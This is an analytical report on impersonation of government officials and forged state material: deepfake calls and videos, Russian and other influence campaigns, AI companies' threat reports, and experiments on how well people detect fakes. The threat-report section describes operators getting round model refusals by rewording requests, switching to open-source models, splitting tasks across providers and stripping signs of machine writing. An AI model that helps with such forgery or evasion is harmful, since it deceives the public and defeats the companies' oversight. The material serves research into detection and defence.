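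In May 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that someone was posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in calls and messages to legislators and business executives. Security Management's *Impersonator Used AI to Mimic U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio's Voice* recounts that the impostor had obtained the contacts in her phone and was using a different number. Some people heard a voice that sounded like hers. According to the *Journal*, recipients became suspicious when the impostor asked questions about Trump that Wiles should have been able to answer, and in one case asked for a cash transfer. The messages were also often ungrammatical and more formal than hers usually were.

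The Rubio impostor contacted at least five people on Signal: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The account's display name looked like an official email address but was not a working one, according to Security Management. Signal users choose their own display names, so the name was not evidence of who was writing. In a cable on 3 July 2025, the State Department warned its staff that the impostor was probably trying to get access to information or accounts. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. The department has not publicly explained how the attempts were detected.

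The FBI first warned about this kind of approach in May 2025 and published a longer warning that December. The Wiles and Rubio cases broadly fit the pattern the FBI describes. An impostor messages the target from an unfamiliar number or account, moves the conversation to an encrypted app, where the target's security staff are less likely to see it, and then makes a request. Only voice cloning requires AI, and the impostor can do without it. The Cardin call differed in using email and live video, but it also began with an unverified contact and ended with questions whose answers would have been useful to a third party.

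In the Cardin and Wiles cases, the targets noticed something wrong with the caller's requests, and neither account attributes their suspicion to a flaw in the voice or picture. Cardin had met Kuleba, and Wiles's contacts were familiar with how she wrote and what she would already know. A stranger could not have made those comparisons, and an impostor who asked only plausible questions would have given the targets much less to notice.

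The FBI advises people to look for distorted faces, unnatural movements, delays in a call and odd word choices, but warns that AI-generated content is often hard to recognise. It also advises them to find the official's number independently and ring back, to agree a secret word with relatives, and never to share a login code. Ringing back is more reliable than looking for flaws because it works however good the imitation is. It can still fail if the impostor controls the official's real phone or account, and a busy minister may not want to spend the time on a routine message.

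### Which cases involved AI

Press reports call nearly all of these cases deepfakes, but the public evidence varies a good deal.

| Case | Public evidence that AI was involved |
|---|---|
| Zelensky, 2022 | The video itself, with visible flaws in the head and body |
| Putin, 2022 | The Kremlin's original video, which has different mouth movements |
| Cardin call, 2024 | A description of the caller, with no published recording |
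| Wiles, 2025 | Recipients' impressions and the belief of officials |
| Rubio, 2025 | A State Department cable, with no published recording |
| Ukrainian lawmakers, 2026 | NewsGuard's finding, as gen-ai.news reports it |
| Jaishankar, 2026 | Original footage with different words, and several detectors |
| Lavrov, 2026 | Statements by the Indian ministry and fact-checkers |

Original footage can prove that someone altered a video, but not that they used AI, since a human mimic could record a new soundtrack. In the Jaishankar case, the ANI footage had already settled whether he made the statement, so the detectors helped only with the question of whether AI was used.

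Outsiders have to rely on what officials and targets said about the private approaches. Their accounts may well be right, but a convincing video call need not involve AI. In June 2022 the mayor of Berlin, Franziska Giffey, spoke by video with a fake Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv, and her office at first described the call as a deepfake. Journalists from the German television programme *Kontraste* then matched the footage to a real interview with Klitschko, which the callers had apparently cut up and replayed. No one has published a recording of the Cardin call that would allow the same check.

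A detector for cloned voices can't catch an impostor who uses only text messages and a stolen contact list, as may have happened in parts of the campaigns to impersonate Wiles and Rubio.

### Counting the cases

In one attempt at a count, Recorded Future's researchers collected 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, then sorted them by hand according to who appeared in them and their apparent purpose. They counted AI-generated audio and video that altered or impersonated a person's voice, face or body. In their methodology, they explain how they sorted the deepfakes but not where they looked, in which languages, or how they confirmed that an item was AI-generated.

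The 82 cases include candidates and journalists, so the total is not a count of attacks on governments. Current and former heads of state or government were the largest group. Other elected and government officials, from ministers to mayors, made up 20 cases (24.4 percent). The most common purpose was fraud (22 cases), such as fake investment advertisements with a minister's face. In 21 cases the forger invented a statement to mislead the public, the category closest to the Zelensky and Lavrov videos. Another 13 were for electioneering. Some of those may not be forgeries, since the category includes campaigns that use AI to make their own candidate speak another language.

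Recorded Future's count doesn't establish its conclusion that deepfakes have had a "tangible" effect on elections, because the count covers what people published, not how they voted. It also doesn't measure how common such fakes are. India's foreign ministry alone denounced at least three between 3 November and 3 December 2026. At that rate, one ministry would find 36 a year, nearly half of Recorded Future's worldwide figure. One month with three known fakes is a poor basis for an annual estimate, but the comparison suggests that totals depend heavily on who is looking for fakes.

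Private approaches are even harder to count. In May 2025 the FBI dated the campaign to impersonate senior American officials to April of that year, but by December it had found activity going back to 2023. The impostors had therefore operated for well over a year without any public warning, and a list of cases compiled in early 2025 would have missed the campaign. The FBI has not said how many people the impostors approached or how many they deceived.

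### Why the cases give no success rate

Nearly all the fakes in these reports eventually failed, but the reports are not good evidence of how often fakes fail. Case reports leave out the fakes that nobody caught, and a target who discovers a fake may prefer to keep quiet.

Reported cases can greatly understate how often impostors succeed. Suppose impostors approach 100 officials and deceive 50. Twenty of the undeceived officials report the approach, and one of the deceived officials later discovers the truth and reports it. The public record then contains 21 cases with one success, a rate of about 5 percent, when the true rate is 50 percent. But if impostors approached only 21 officials and deceived one, and all 21 reported it, the record would be the same and the true rate would be about 5 percent. Nobody can tell which situation produced the record without knowing how often deceived and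 undeceived targets come forward.

To solve this, the investigators would need to find a set of impersonation attempts without relying on the targets' suspicions, rather than collect more reports of the same kind. They could, for instance, seize an impostor's account, contact everyone in its message history, and count how many had replied, sent a document or given up a code.

Reports of public fakes are biased in a different way. Nobody can hide a video that thousands of people have watched, but fact-checkers choose what to examine, and they tend to choose items that are already spreading. Their lists therefore overrepresent fakes with large audiences, obvious flaws or traceable footage. A skilful fake of a deputy minister that only a few hundred people saw is likely to be missing.

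It is also unclear what should count as success. The Zelensky video reached television and the web but apparently did not persuade soldiers to surrender. The Trump message fooled a member of parliament, but it is not known whether its maker intended that. The false Kuleba got a live conversation with Cardin, the chairman of the foreign relations committee, until his questions brought it to an end. The call seems to have failed if the aim was to record Cardin saying something embarrassing about missiles, but it worked if the aim was to find out whether a fake minister could get past a senator's staff.

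## Investigations of campaigns that fake ministries, agencies and their papers

Case reports start from a fake that somebody noticed. Investigators of a long-running campaign start from traces the operator left, such as a server or a batch of accounts opened on the same day, and follow them to forgeries that nobody had reported. Their collections therefore include failures, such as videos with only four views, and occasionally the operator's own progress reports. With this material, they can often show who made a set of forgeries and roughly how widely it spread, but seldom whether readers believed it.

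### How a standing campaign works

A campaign's operators first fake an item, such as a ministry web page, an agency's video notice or a scanned letter. They post it somewhere that looks like a genuine source, and a network of accounts spreads the link. They then need someone with a real audience to quote it, perhaps a politician, a newsroom or the sponsor's own state media. Money and software help with the earlier steps, but getting quoted usually depends on people the operators do not control.

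Researchers often grade a campaign's impact on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One content stays within one community on one platform. Category Three content spreads through several communities on several platforms, and Category Four content reaches mainstream media. The top category covers content that provokes a policy response. The Macron-Burnham transcript would presumably qualify, because Moscow summoned two ambassadors over it.

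### Doppelganger and its copy of the French foreign ministry

In June 2023 French authorities announced that a Russian campaign had copied their foreign ministry's website. The copy carried a false notice of a 1.5 percent tax on every monetary transaction to pay for military aid to Ukraine. The campaign, which researchers call Doppelganger, had been copying news sites such as *Le Monde* and *Der Spiegel* since 2022, and in the summer of 2023 it also copied NATO's website. A tax notice suits a false government site because citizens checking a rumour about a new tax would expect to find the notice there.

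Fake accounts on social media posted links that led to the campaign's sites through a chain of intermediate pages. Qurium, a Swedish organisation that investigates digital attacks, found that the campaign filtered visitors by location. Readers in the target country reached the forgery, while people elsewhere might see nothing suspicious. This made the copies harder for foreign researchers and moderators to find.

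The evidence about Doppelganger's operator is unusually good. When the US Justice Department seized 32 of the campaign's domains in September 2024, it published internal papers of the Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor that Meduza's sources blame for the Macron-Burnham transcript. The papers included notes of meetings with officials of Russia's presidential administration. That same month, several European newsrooms reported on a leak from the agency.

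The leaked papers are much weaker evidence of the campaign's effects. In them, the agency claimed 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024. Thomas Rid, a scholar of disinformation, argued in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that the contractors exaggerated their influence to the people paying them and treated Western exposés as proof of success. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found that Doppelganger's staff were using its products and removed their accounts in May 2024. It rated none of the five operations it described that month above Category Two for impact.

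The false ministry page could have been useful to Doppelganger even though few people in France read it. The campaign's second aim was for Russian media to quote its articles to Russians as if they were Western.

### Operation Overload and the false FBI videos

Operation Overload, which other researchers call Matryoshka or Storm-1679, depends less on websites and more on short videos. It impersonates law enforcement agencies as well as media outlets and academics, according to *Stolen voices* (2025), an article by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank.

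Researchers have attributed to the campaign several videos that used the FBI's name around the November 2024 US election. One told Americans to vote remotely because of a terrorist threat at polling stations. Another used an invented FBI press release to allege that the managers of five prisons had rigged inmates' votes. The FBI disowned both on election day. It could hardly have stayed silent, since voters who stayed home that day could not vote later, but its denial also put the videos in the national news.

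The operators want such coverage. They post large amounts of fake content in the hope that real accounts will share some of it or news outlets will cover it, according to Copeland in *What the names of a Russian disinformation operation say about its tactics*. They also send their fakes to newsrooms and fact-checkers and ask them to investigate. Amaury Lesplingart of the Finnish analytics firm CheckFirst says in AAP FactCheck's *Russian fake news content targeting Ukraine president's wife spreads online* that the purpose is to overload the people who check disinformation. The number of published debunkings is therefore a poor measure of how badly the campaign is doing.

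View counts are also unreliable. Lesplingart told AAP that non-human traffic inflates them, so a video nobody watched can look popular. Some of the accounts that spread the fakes also impersonate real people. In early 2025 the campaign opened accounts on Bluesky, then a fairly new social network, in the names of political candidates, university staff and others who had not yet joined.

Counts of posts are more reliable. Before Germany's state and municipal elections of September 2026, Maristany de las Casas (2026), in *An old dog with no new tricks*, identified 269 Overload posts in 21 days, about 13 a day, with the federal government among the targets. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, analysed 43 of the campaign's fakes from 30 January 2026 onwards, around the time of the Winter Olympics. Independent researchers had passed these to the BBC, so they are not a random sample.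 Not all of them were forged government statements, and one involved an Olympic press conference.

It is much less clear who runs Overload than who ran Doppelganger. Maristany de las Casas calls Overload a Russian operation aligned with the Kremlin. Bulin, in *BBC: Russians are running a massive fake campaign at the Olympics*, reports BBC Verify's view that almost nothing is known about where the campaign operates, who runs it or whether it really has ties to the Kremlin. The two descriptions are compatible because "aligned" refers to what the videos argue and whom they attack, and does not require evidence of who gives the orders.

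### Storm-1516 and the French presidential race

Storm-1516 usually puts more work into each story. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, says the campaign uses deepfakes and videos of varying quality, some with amateur actors, mainly to discredit Ukraine's government and to target European leaders during elections. The agency had documented 77 operations by 5 March 2025, or about four a month since August 2023. By July 2026 the total was at least 205, according to InternetUA's *France records first Russian disinformation attack on the 2027 presidential election* (2026), which cites *Le Figaro*. That is nearly eight a month since the earlier count. The campaign may have sped up, or VIGINUM may have become better at recognising its work.

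In February 2026, French authorities detected a story about Emmanuel Macron and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein on a falsified news site, published under the name and photograph of a real reporter. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* recounts that the forgers had already put 91 fake articles under his name, so that a suspicious reader who looked him up on the site would find a body of work. A pro-Russian account with a French-speaking audience reposted the story, and accounts that VIGINUM believes were paid spread it further. The story had over a million views before the site closed later that day.

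The first attack on a declared candidate for the April 2027 presidential election was less successful. In July 2026, false rumours circulated about the health of Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister. Sources told *Le Figaro* that the rumours had not spread widely and were fairly easy to refute.

Later that month the campaign turned to Raphaël Glucksmann, a member of the European Parliament who was expected to stand. A site imitating the news outlet Blast alleged a plot to boost his candidacy. Glucksmann described false documents, AI-generated voices and a "completely fake video", according to The Straits Times' *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026). Meduza's *How Russia is impersonating French news outlets* (2026) reports that the journalist Edwy Plenel confirmed a circulating video used a fake version of his voice. Overload, meanwhile,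 attacked a third politician, Gabriel Attal, with eight videos imitating French newsrooms.

None of these attacks copied a French ministry. Readers expect newspapers, not ministries, to expose a candidate's illness or a bribe, so a smear is more believable in a fake newspaper. Impersonating a government is more useful when the lie is about something only a government can do, such as raising a tax or closing a polling station.

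### Tracing a forgery to its maker

Investigators can use technical links to settle whether an item is authentic without judging its wording. If a page in a foreign ministry's name is on the same private server as a dozen false newspapers, the ministry almost certainly did not publish it. But some links are stronger evidence than others.

Domain registrations record dates and sometimes locations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuses of the company's language model Claude, traces about 70 false local-news sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The domains were all bought from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Such a cluster of purchases suggests a single buyer but rarely identifies them, because registrars usually hide the owner's details. A domain's name can also mislead. Anthropic found that the owner of a domain imitating the French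 national police was using it to brand a shop for stolen card data, although the name suggested preparation for a forgery.

Hosting provided the firmer link in the LKM case. All the sites ran behind one deployment, whose identifier led to a single operator's account. An ordinary shared address proves much less, since a commercial host may keep thousands of unrelated customers on it. Investigators therefore look for several links. VIGINUM's *Rokh Solis*, on a foreign campaign around the French municipal elections of March 2026, relies on technical features that four websites had in common and suspicious accounts' coordinated promotion of them.

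Reused templates, slogans and images are easy to find but easy to copy. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) used an awkward Japanese hashtag, meaning "right-wing symbiont", to connect a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement to a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The user's status report mentioned the hashtag, and new accounts had started posting it at a time that roughly fit the report. Few people would invent such a clumsy phrase independently, but anyone who had seen it could repeat it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes another Chinese case, in which an account posted images that a different operation had shared earlier. OpenAI judged that this overlap was not enough to prove a connection.

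The creation dates of accounts can be very strong evidence that one operator runs them. OpenAI found five Bluesky accounts that appeared to impersonate the Chinese dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024. If five people each picked a day of the year at random, the chance of them all picking the same one would be 1 in 365⁴, or about 1 in 18 billion. People don't join social networks at random, and a news event can bring in crowds, but it is unlikely to lead five people to impersonate the same man independently. The shared date does not identify the operator, though, since a lone prankster could open five accounts in an afternoon.

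Simultaneous publication is weaker evidence of common control. The LKM sites once posted nearly identical articles on Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, but honest newspapers that subscribe to the same news agency do something similar.

Internal papers and careless remarks are the best evidence of who an operator is. Anthropic describes Iranian users who used foreign phone numbers and VPNs to hide where they were, but then named their own institutions in conversation with Claude. The official branding in their documents' footers matched those institutions. A forger could fake a leak or plant such clues, so investigators need to check them against evidence the source could not have arranged, such as payments or server records. Authentic papers can also contain false claims, as the Social Design Agency's boasts show.

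Identifying the operator may not identify the sponsor. LKM changed its political line depending on who was paying, and Anthropic could not confirm who those customers were. In the Philippe case, the French security source who blamed Storm-1516 did not explain how investigators had identified the network, so outsiders cannot judge the attribution.

### What AI companies find in their own records

Companies that sell access to language models can see a campaign while its staff are still drafting material. Their threat reports show that operators use the models for much more than writing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social networks and had it polish their work reports. Forged official text appears in only a few cases, and the evidence for it varies.

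The clearest case comes from the Central African Republic. Anthropic removed the account of a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, who produced daily content for Radio Lengo Songo, a station set up by the Wagner mercenary group. The user also forged documents of the defence ministry and the gendarmerie, the militarised police, from original design files. A forgery made from the real files can have a perfect layout, so comparing letterheads would not expose it. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants, in order to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, and the user switched to anonymous sources. Anthropic does not say how much of the forged documents' wording came from Claude, or whether they deceived anyone.

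The Chinese evidence is less direct. The ChatGPT user asked for help editing reports on "cyber special operations". According to these reports, operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. The user also quoted a security official as saying that colleagues had forged papers from an American county court and shown them to a social media platform to get content removed, but had not carried the attempt through. OpenAI could match some of the user's other claims to public posts, but not these, and it does not suggest that ChatGPT produced the forgeries.

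An Iranian case is harder to classify. A director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of a state propaganda organisation, used Claude to write messages in the official voice of a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological military force. Anthropic counts this as impersonation, but officials often write for one another, and the messages would have been authentic if the spokesman had approved them.

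A campaign that Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates did the reverse, trying to pass off a state's words as those of independent witnesses. Its operator used the identity of a Sudanese human rights organisation and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the Emirates.

In a Malaysian case reported by Anthropic, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, used Claude to build a commercial platform for manipulating elections. The platform combined census and voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies with about a thousand fake accounts on X and a false news site, Malaysia Pulse. The operators also fabricated intelligence dossiers accusing an opposition politician and civil society groups, but Anthropic does not say that these carried a government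 agency's name, so they may not have been forged state papers. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two.

The case is awkward for the Malaysian government. The platform's records included a request for a million artificial views for the sitting prime minister's account, and its makers had sought a contract with the national communications regulator, apparently without success. On 17 November 2026, the communications ministry told parliament that the regulator was asking Anthropic for more information, according to Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), an AFP story on a Danish fact-checking site.

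Across all these campaigns, the amount of content is a poor guide to its audience.

| Operation | Output | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese "cyber special operations" (one unit's own figures) | Over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms | Fewer than 150 posts with over 300 shares or comments |
| LKM's false news sites | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Mostly little observable engagement |
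| Rybar, a pro-Russian network | Seven tweets from a single ChatGPT prompt, six of them traced | From 57 to over 150,000 views each |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Daily broadcasts | Category Four, with no audience figure |
| Storm-1516's Macron-Epstein story | One story, after 91 filler articles | Over a million views in a day |

By the Chinese unit's own figures, fewer than 0.3 percent of its posts drew a substantial response. One prompt produced all the Rybar tweets, which makes them close to a natural experiment. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and the least-viewed from one with 827, so OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than whether AI had written the text. The same should hold for forged state papers, as the spread of the Macron-Burnham transcript suggests.

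Some operators also try to remove the signs of machine writing. The user in Bangui told Claude to avoid its usual formatting. In a Russian operation aimed at Africa, the user sometimes asked ChatGPT to avoid long dashes. Someone also deleted the dashes from an article that a Ghanaian news site published, garbling the text.

### DCWeekly before and after a language model

Threat reports rarely show how much a model helped an operation, because the company publishing the report usually has no record of the operation's work without a model. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an operation with records from before and after it adopted one. DCWeekly, a site with ties to Russia, posed as an American newspaper and carried stories from the campaign now called Storm-1516. At first it mostly published lightly altered articles from other outlets. In September 2023 its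 staff began rewriting such articles with an OpenAI model, and they sometimes left their instructions in the published text.

The researchers compared articles from before and after the change and found that the site published more afterwards, on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, Americans read articles from both periods, and the AI-assisted ones were no less persuasive. This was a strict test, because the earlier articles were largely the work of professional journalists at the outlets DCWeekly had copied.

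The study has no comparison site that kept working without AI. If DCWeekly's sponsors also increased its budget or hired staff that September, the study could not separate the effect of those changes from the effect of AI. The leftover instructions prove that the staff used a model, but not that the model caused the whole increase. The survey detected no drop in persuasiveness, but it may have missed a small one.

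DCWeekly impersonated a newspaper. For someone faking a letter from a ministry, more articles on such a site would provide a plausible setting, though they would not help make the letter itself convincing. A leaked document is more believable on a site with hundreds of ordinary stories than on an empty one, as the 91 articles under the stolen byline suggest.

### Campaigns that nobody sees

An AI company can watch only its own service. OpenAI's Chinese user asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on clearly the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports also mentioned models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and run on their own computers without any company seeing the requests. An Anthropic employee told Axios that some users had moved to open-source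 models after the company's safeguards got in their way (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026).

Even operators who use commercial models may split the work between companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a probably Russian operation that had ChatGPT write prompts apparently intended for another company's video generator. OpenAI could read the prompts, but the other company might have seen only a request for a harmless-looking clip.

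Forging one letter also takes little work. Someone who asks a model for a two-page memo in formal French, then adds the letterhead by hand, looks much like a civil servant at work. The operators in the threat reports exposed themselves through volume, repeated instructions and remarks about their employers, but a single forgery requires none of these.

Tips from outsiders affect which campaigns investigators find. Anthropic found the Bangui account after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian activity in Africa, and a Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI. Totals also depend on who is looking. France was the target of 107 foreign disinformation campaigns in 2025, more than any other European country except Ukraine, according to figures from the EU's diplomatic service cited in *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*. France is an important target,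 but it also has an agency whose staff look for such campaigns full time. Russian cases may also be prominent partly because more people look for them.

Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic presents its cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse, so readers cannot use them to estimate what share of influence operations forge government documents. Companies have a reason to report successful refusals and early bans, which reflect well on them. Outsiders can check the domains and public posts that a company names, but not the conversations that its attributions largely depend on.

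Governments also withhold details. David (2026), in *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d'opérations »*, reported that the French interior minister spoke in October 2026 of about a hundred foreign digital operations against the presidential race since the summer. Press accounts had described only a handful. The rest may have been trivial, or the ministry may count each burst of posts as an operation, where a journalist would count a whole story as one.

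In principle, investigators could use two independent lists to estimate the total number of campaigns, including those missing from both. Suppose one team finds 20 campaigns and another finds 15, with five on both lists. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's campaigns, which suggests that it has found about a quarter of all campaigns, so the total would be about 60. But investigators share tips, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If sharing raised the overlap to ten, the same calculation would give a total of only 30.

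## Experiments on whether people recognise and believe fakes

In an experiment, researchers decide who sees a fake and can ask each person what they thought of it, which they can't do in most investigations of campaigns. They usually include genuine clips too, so they can also measure how often people dismiss these as fake.

### Political speeches as text, sound and video

*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, mainly on short speeches attributed to Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Half of the 32 speeches in the main set were real. For the rest, the researchers wrote false scripts, hired actors to read them in imitation of the presidents, and used lip-synchronisation software to fit real footage to the new words. Participants got some speeches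 as transcripts and others as audio, silent video or video with sound.

The 501 people in the first experiment knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the right answer after each one. Another 41,313 people found the experiment's website through search engines or the news and took the same test. A later experiment with 1,006 people used better fakes with cloned voices and gave participants neither feedback nor any hint of how many fakes to expect. The table gives the share of correct answers.

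| Format | 501 recruits | 41,313 website visitors | 1,006 recruits, better fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 65% (includes clips without subtitles) | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% | 74% |

Text was the hardest format because readers of a transcript can judge only the words. Someone forging a video must also get the voice, lips and timing right, and a viewer needs to catch only one mistake. The false scripts were also decent imitations, since the researchers chose statements that resembled each president's way of talking. The website visitors did worse than chance on transcripts, so their sense of what Trump or Biden would say misled them. Current language models probably make the task harder, since ChatGPT's imitations already seemed authentic to the British readers in Herbold and colleagues'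 study.

The researchers balanced the test set between speeches that fitted the president's known views and speeches that contradicted them, so readers would have gained little by calling every surprising speech fake. Real forgeries are not balanced this way. Some forgers need the impostor to say something odd, as the false Kuleba did when he asked Senator Cardin about missiles and made him suspicious. Others write exactly what their audience expects, and people who judge those fakes by plausibility will be confidently wrong, as Peskov was about the Macron-Burnham transcript.

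Real politicians also say surprising things. In the second experiment, 302 people judged videos of several politicians. The genuine clip they most often mistook for a fake was an open-microphone recording of Barack Obama telling Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, that he would have more flexibility after his election. The fake they most often believed showed Trump professing phenomenal respect for women, which is similar to things he has said.

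Cloned voices made the fakes harder to spot. Viewers in that experiment identified 83 percent of the presidential fakes voiced by an actor but only 72 percent of those with a voice cloned by the company ElevenLabs. They recognised 86 percent of the genuine presidential clips as genuine. The fakes date from 2023, so the 72 percent figure may not hold for newer ones.

Another experiment, with 206 people, suggests that real footage makes a fake voice more believable. In half of the clips, the researchers replaced the president's voice with that of an actor reading the same words, so the lips still matched. People who only heard the clips attributed 55 percent of them to an actor, while people who also saw the footage attributed 45 percent. A forger who dubs a real speech and then alters the lip movements to match would presumably get some of the same benefit.

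### Cloned voices on their own

In January 2024, thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a recorded call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A magician had made the recording for $150 with ElevenLabs software. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) used the same company's software to clone the voices of 220 Americans and tested 604 listeners.

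About half of the listeners heard two clips at a time and judged whether the speaker was the same, with no mention of AI. The typical listener said "same person" for every pair of genuine clips from one speaker, for 83 percent of pairs that combined a speaker with their AI clone, and for only 11 percent of pairs from two different people with similar voices. The other listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They were right about 67.4 percent of the real voices and 60.8 percent of the clones.

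The clones sounded like the right person about four times in five, so recognising a minister's voice on the telephone is weak evidence that the minister is calling. However, the listeners heard clips that averaged about five seconds, from speakers they didn't know, and they did better with longer clips. A colleague on a ten-minute call would have more to judge by, but may also face a better clone than any ElevenLabs could produce in 2024.

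### Pooled results and newer video generators

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers. LastPass, a password-management company, quotes it as reporting that 86,155 participants had an overall accuracy of 55.54 percent, which was not significantly above chance. The preprint's title, *As good as chance*, overstates this finding, because people's true average accuracy may still be somewhat above 50 percent. The average also combines different media and generators of different ages, so it is a poor guide to how well people would detect any particular fake.

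*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), a newer meta-analysis limited to faces, found that in experiments that tried to improve people's performance, accuracy reached 62.2 percent, so more than a third of answers were still wrong.

Two recent studies used video generators released in 2025. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, such as people cooking or glaciers melting. The fakes were made with OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. Each person judged 18 clips, half of them AI-generated. On average, participants judged 62.5 percent of the clips correctly, and individual scores ranged from 22 to 100 percent. Under the usual statistical assumptions, their average sensitivity corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.68.

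Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found a similar average of 60 percent among 87 viewers, but the results varied widely by technique. Viewers identified 79 percent of clips in which software had animated a still picture, 49 percent of clips in which it had extended real footage beyond the edges of the frame, and 43 percent of clips that Veo 3 had generated from a written description. The clips for each technique came from a different program, so the researchers cannot tell whether the technique or the program made the difference.

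Sarfraz and colleagues also conclude that viewers tended to assume clips were synthetic, but their averages suggest a slight lean the other way. Viewers correctly identified 64 percent of the real clips and about 57 percent of the fakes, which means they answered "AI-generated" for only about 47 percent of all clips, although half were fake. Only the real nature scenes fit the conclusion, since viewers took just over half of those for fakes. Xue and colleagues' participants hardly leaned either way.

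None of these clips showed a known politician speaking, so the results do not measure how often people would recognise a current deepfake of a president as fake. They are more relevant to fake video notices that impersonate an agency, because those do not need to show a familiar face.

Xue and colleagues also asked people how good they thought they were at spotting fakes. On average, participants were 64 percent certain of each answer, which was close to their actual accuracy, but they ranked themselves nearly 13 places too high among 100 Americans. People who were more certain than their scores justified were also more willing to share the clips with family or friends. The study is correlational, so we can't tell whether certainty makes people share. It does suggest that the people who pass fakes on aren't simply those who are worst at spotting them.

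### Believing a false scandal

Someone can fail to notice that a clip is synthetic and still doubt what the politician in it supposedly said, so Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, measured belief. With an actor and industry partners, they made new deepfakes of political scandals and compared them with the same kind of false story told as text or audio. The deepfakes convinced over 40 percent of a representative sample of Americans, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* reports 42 percent for video, 44 percent for audio and 42 percent for text.

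The video lowered people's opinion of its target, Senator Elizabeth Warren, only slightly more than the other formats did, and it was no more provocative than an ordinary attack advertisement. In a second task, participants sorted real clips from fakes and often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes. The article was published in 2025, but Groh and colleagues had already cited a 2021 version, so its evidence concerns fairly primitive fakes.

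Video was no more or less convincing than text here, whereas Groh and colleagues' participants judged video much better than text. One likely reason is that people in the first task were reacting to a scandal, while Groh and colleagues' participants were looking for fabrications. Seeing a speaker's lips helps little if the viewer isn't checking them. As another reason, Groh and colleagues suggest that the results of experiments with only a few clips depend heavily on which clips the researchers picked.

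*Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) combined 24 experiments, with 20,685 participants in ten countries, and found that deepfakes heightened people's emotions. A forger who wants voters to feel disgust at a minister may succeed even with viewers who doubt the video.

### Whether a warning removes the influence

A government that discovers a fake will usually say so, and a platform may add a label. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested the effect of such warnings in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In their first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, a fictional local official called John Carter seemed to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. In the third, with 223 people in Britain, a fictional vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating a burger. Some participants saw a deepfake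 and others saw a real recording of an actor. Before the video, some read a reminder that deepfakes exist, and some read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake".

The table gives the share of people in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General reminder | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
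| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Burger, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Burger, real recording | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

When background noise hid Carter's confession, only about one viewer in ten thought him guilty on the basis of the video. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's influence in the bribery case. Disbelief in the warning does not explain the remaining influence. In the first experiment, 28 of the 52 people who saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on the video to find Carter guilty.

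The set-up may explain part of this. Carter was invented for the experiment, and participants know almost nothing about him apart from the video. Someone who treats the experiment as a story may reasonably conclude that, in the story, he did it. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out. A warning may work better against a fake video of Macron, because viewers have years of other information about him. The groups were also small, with 34 to 60 people for each figure in the table.

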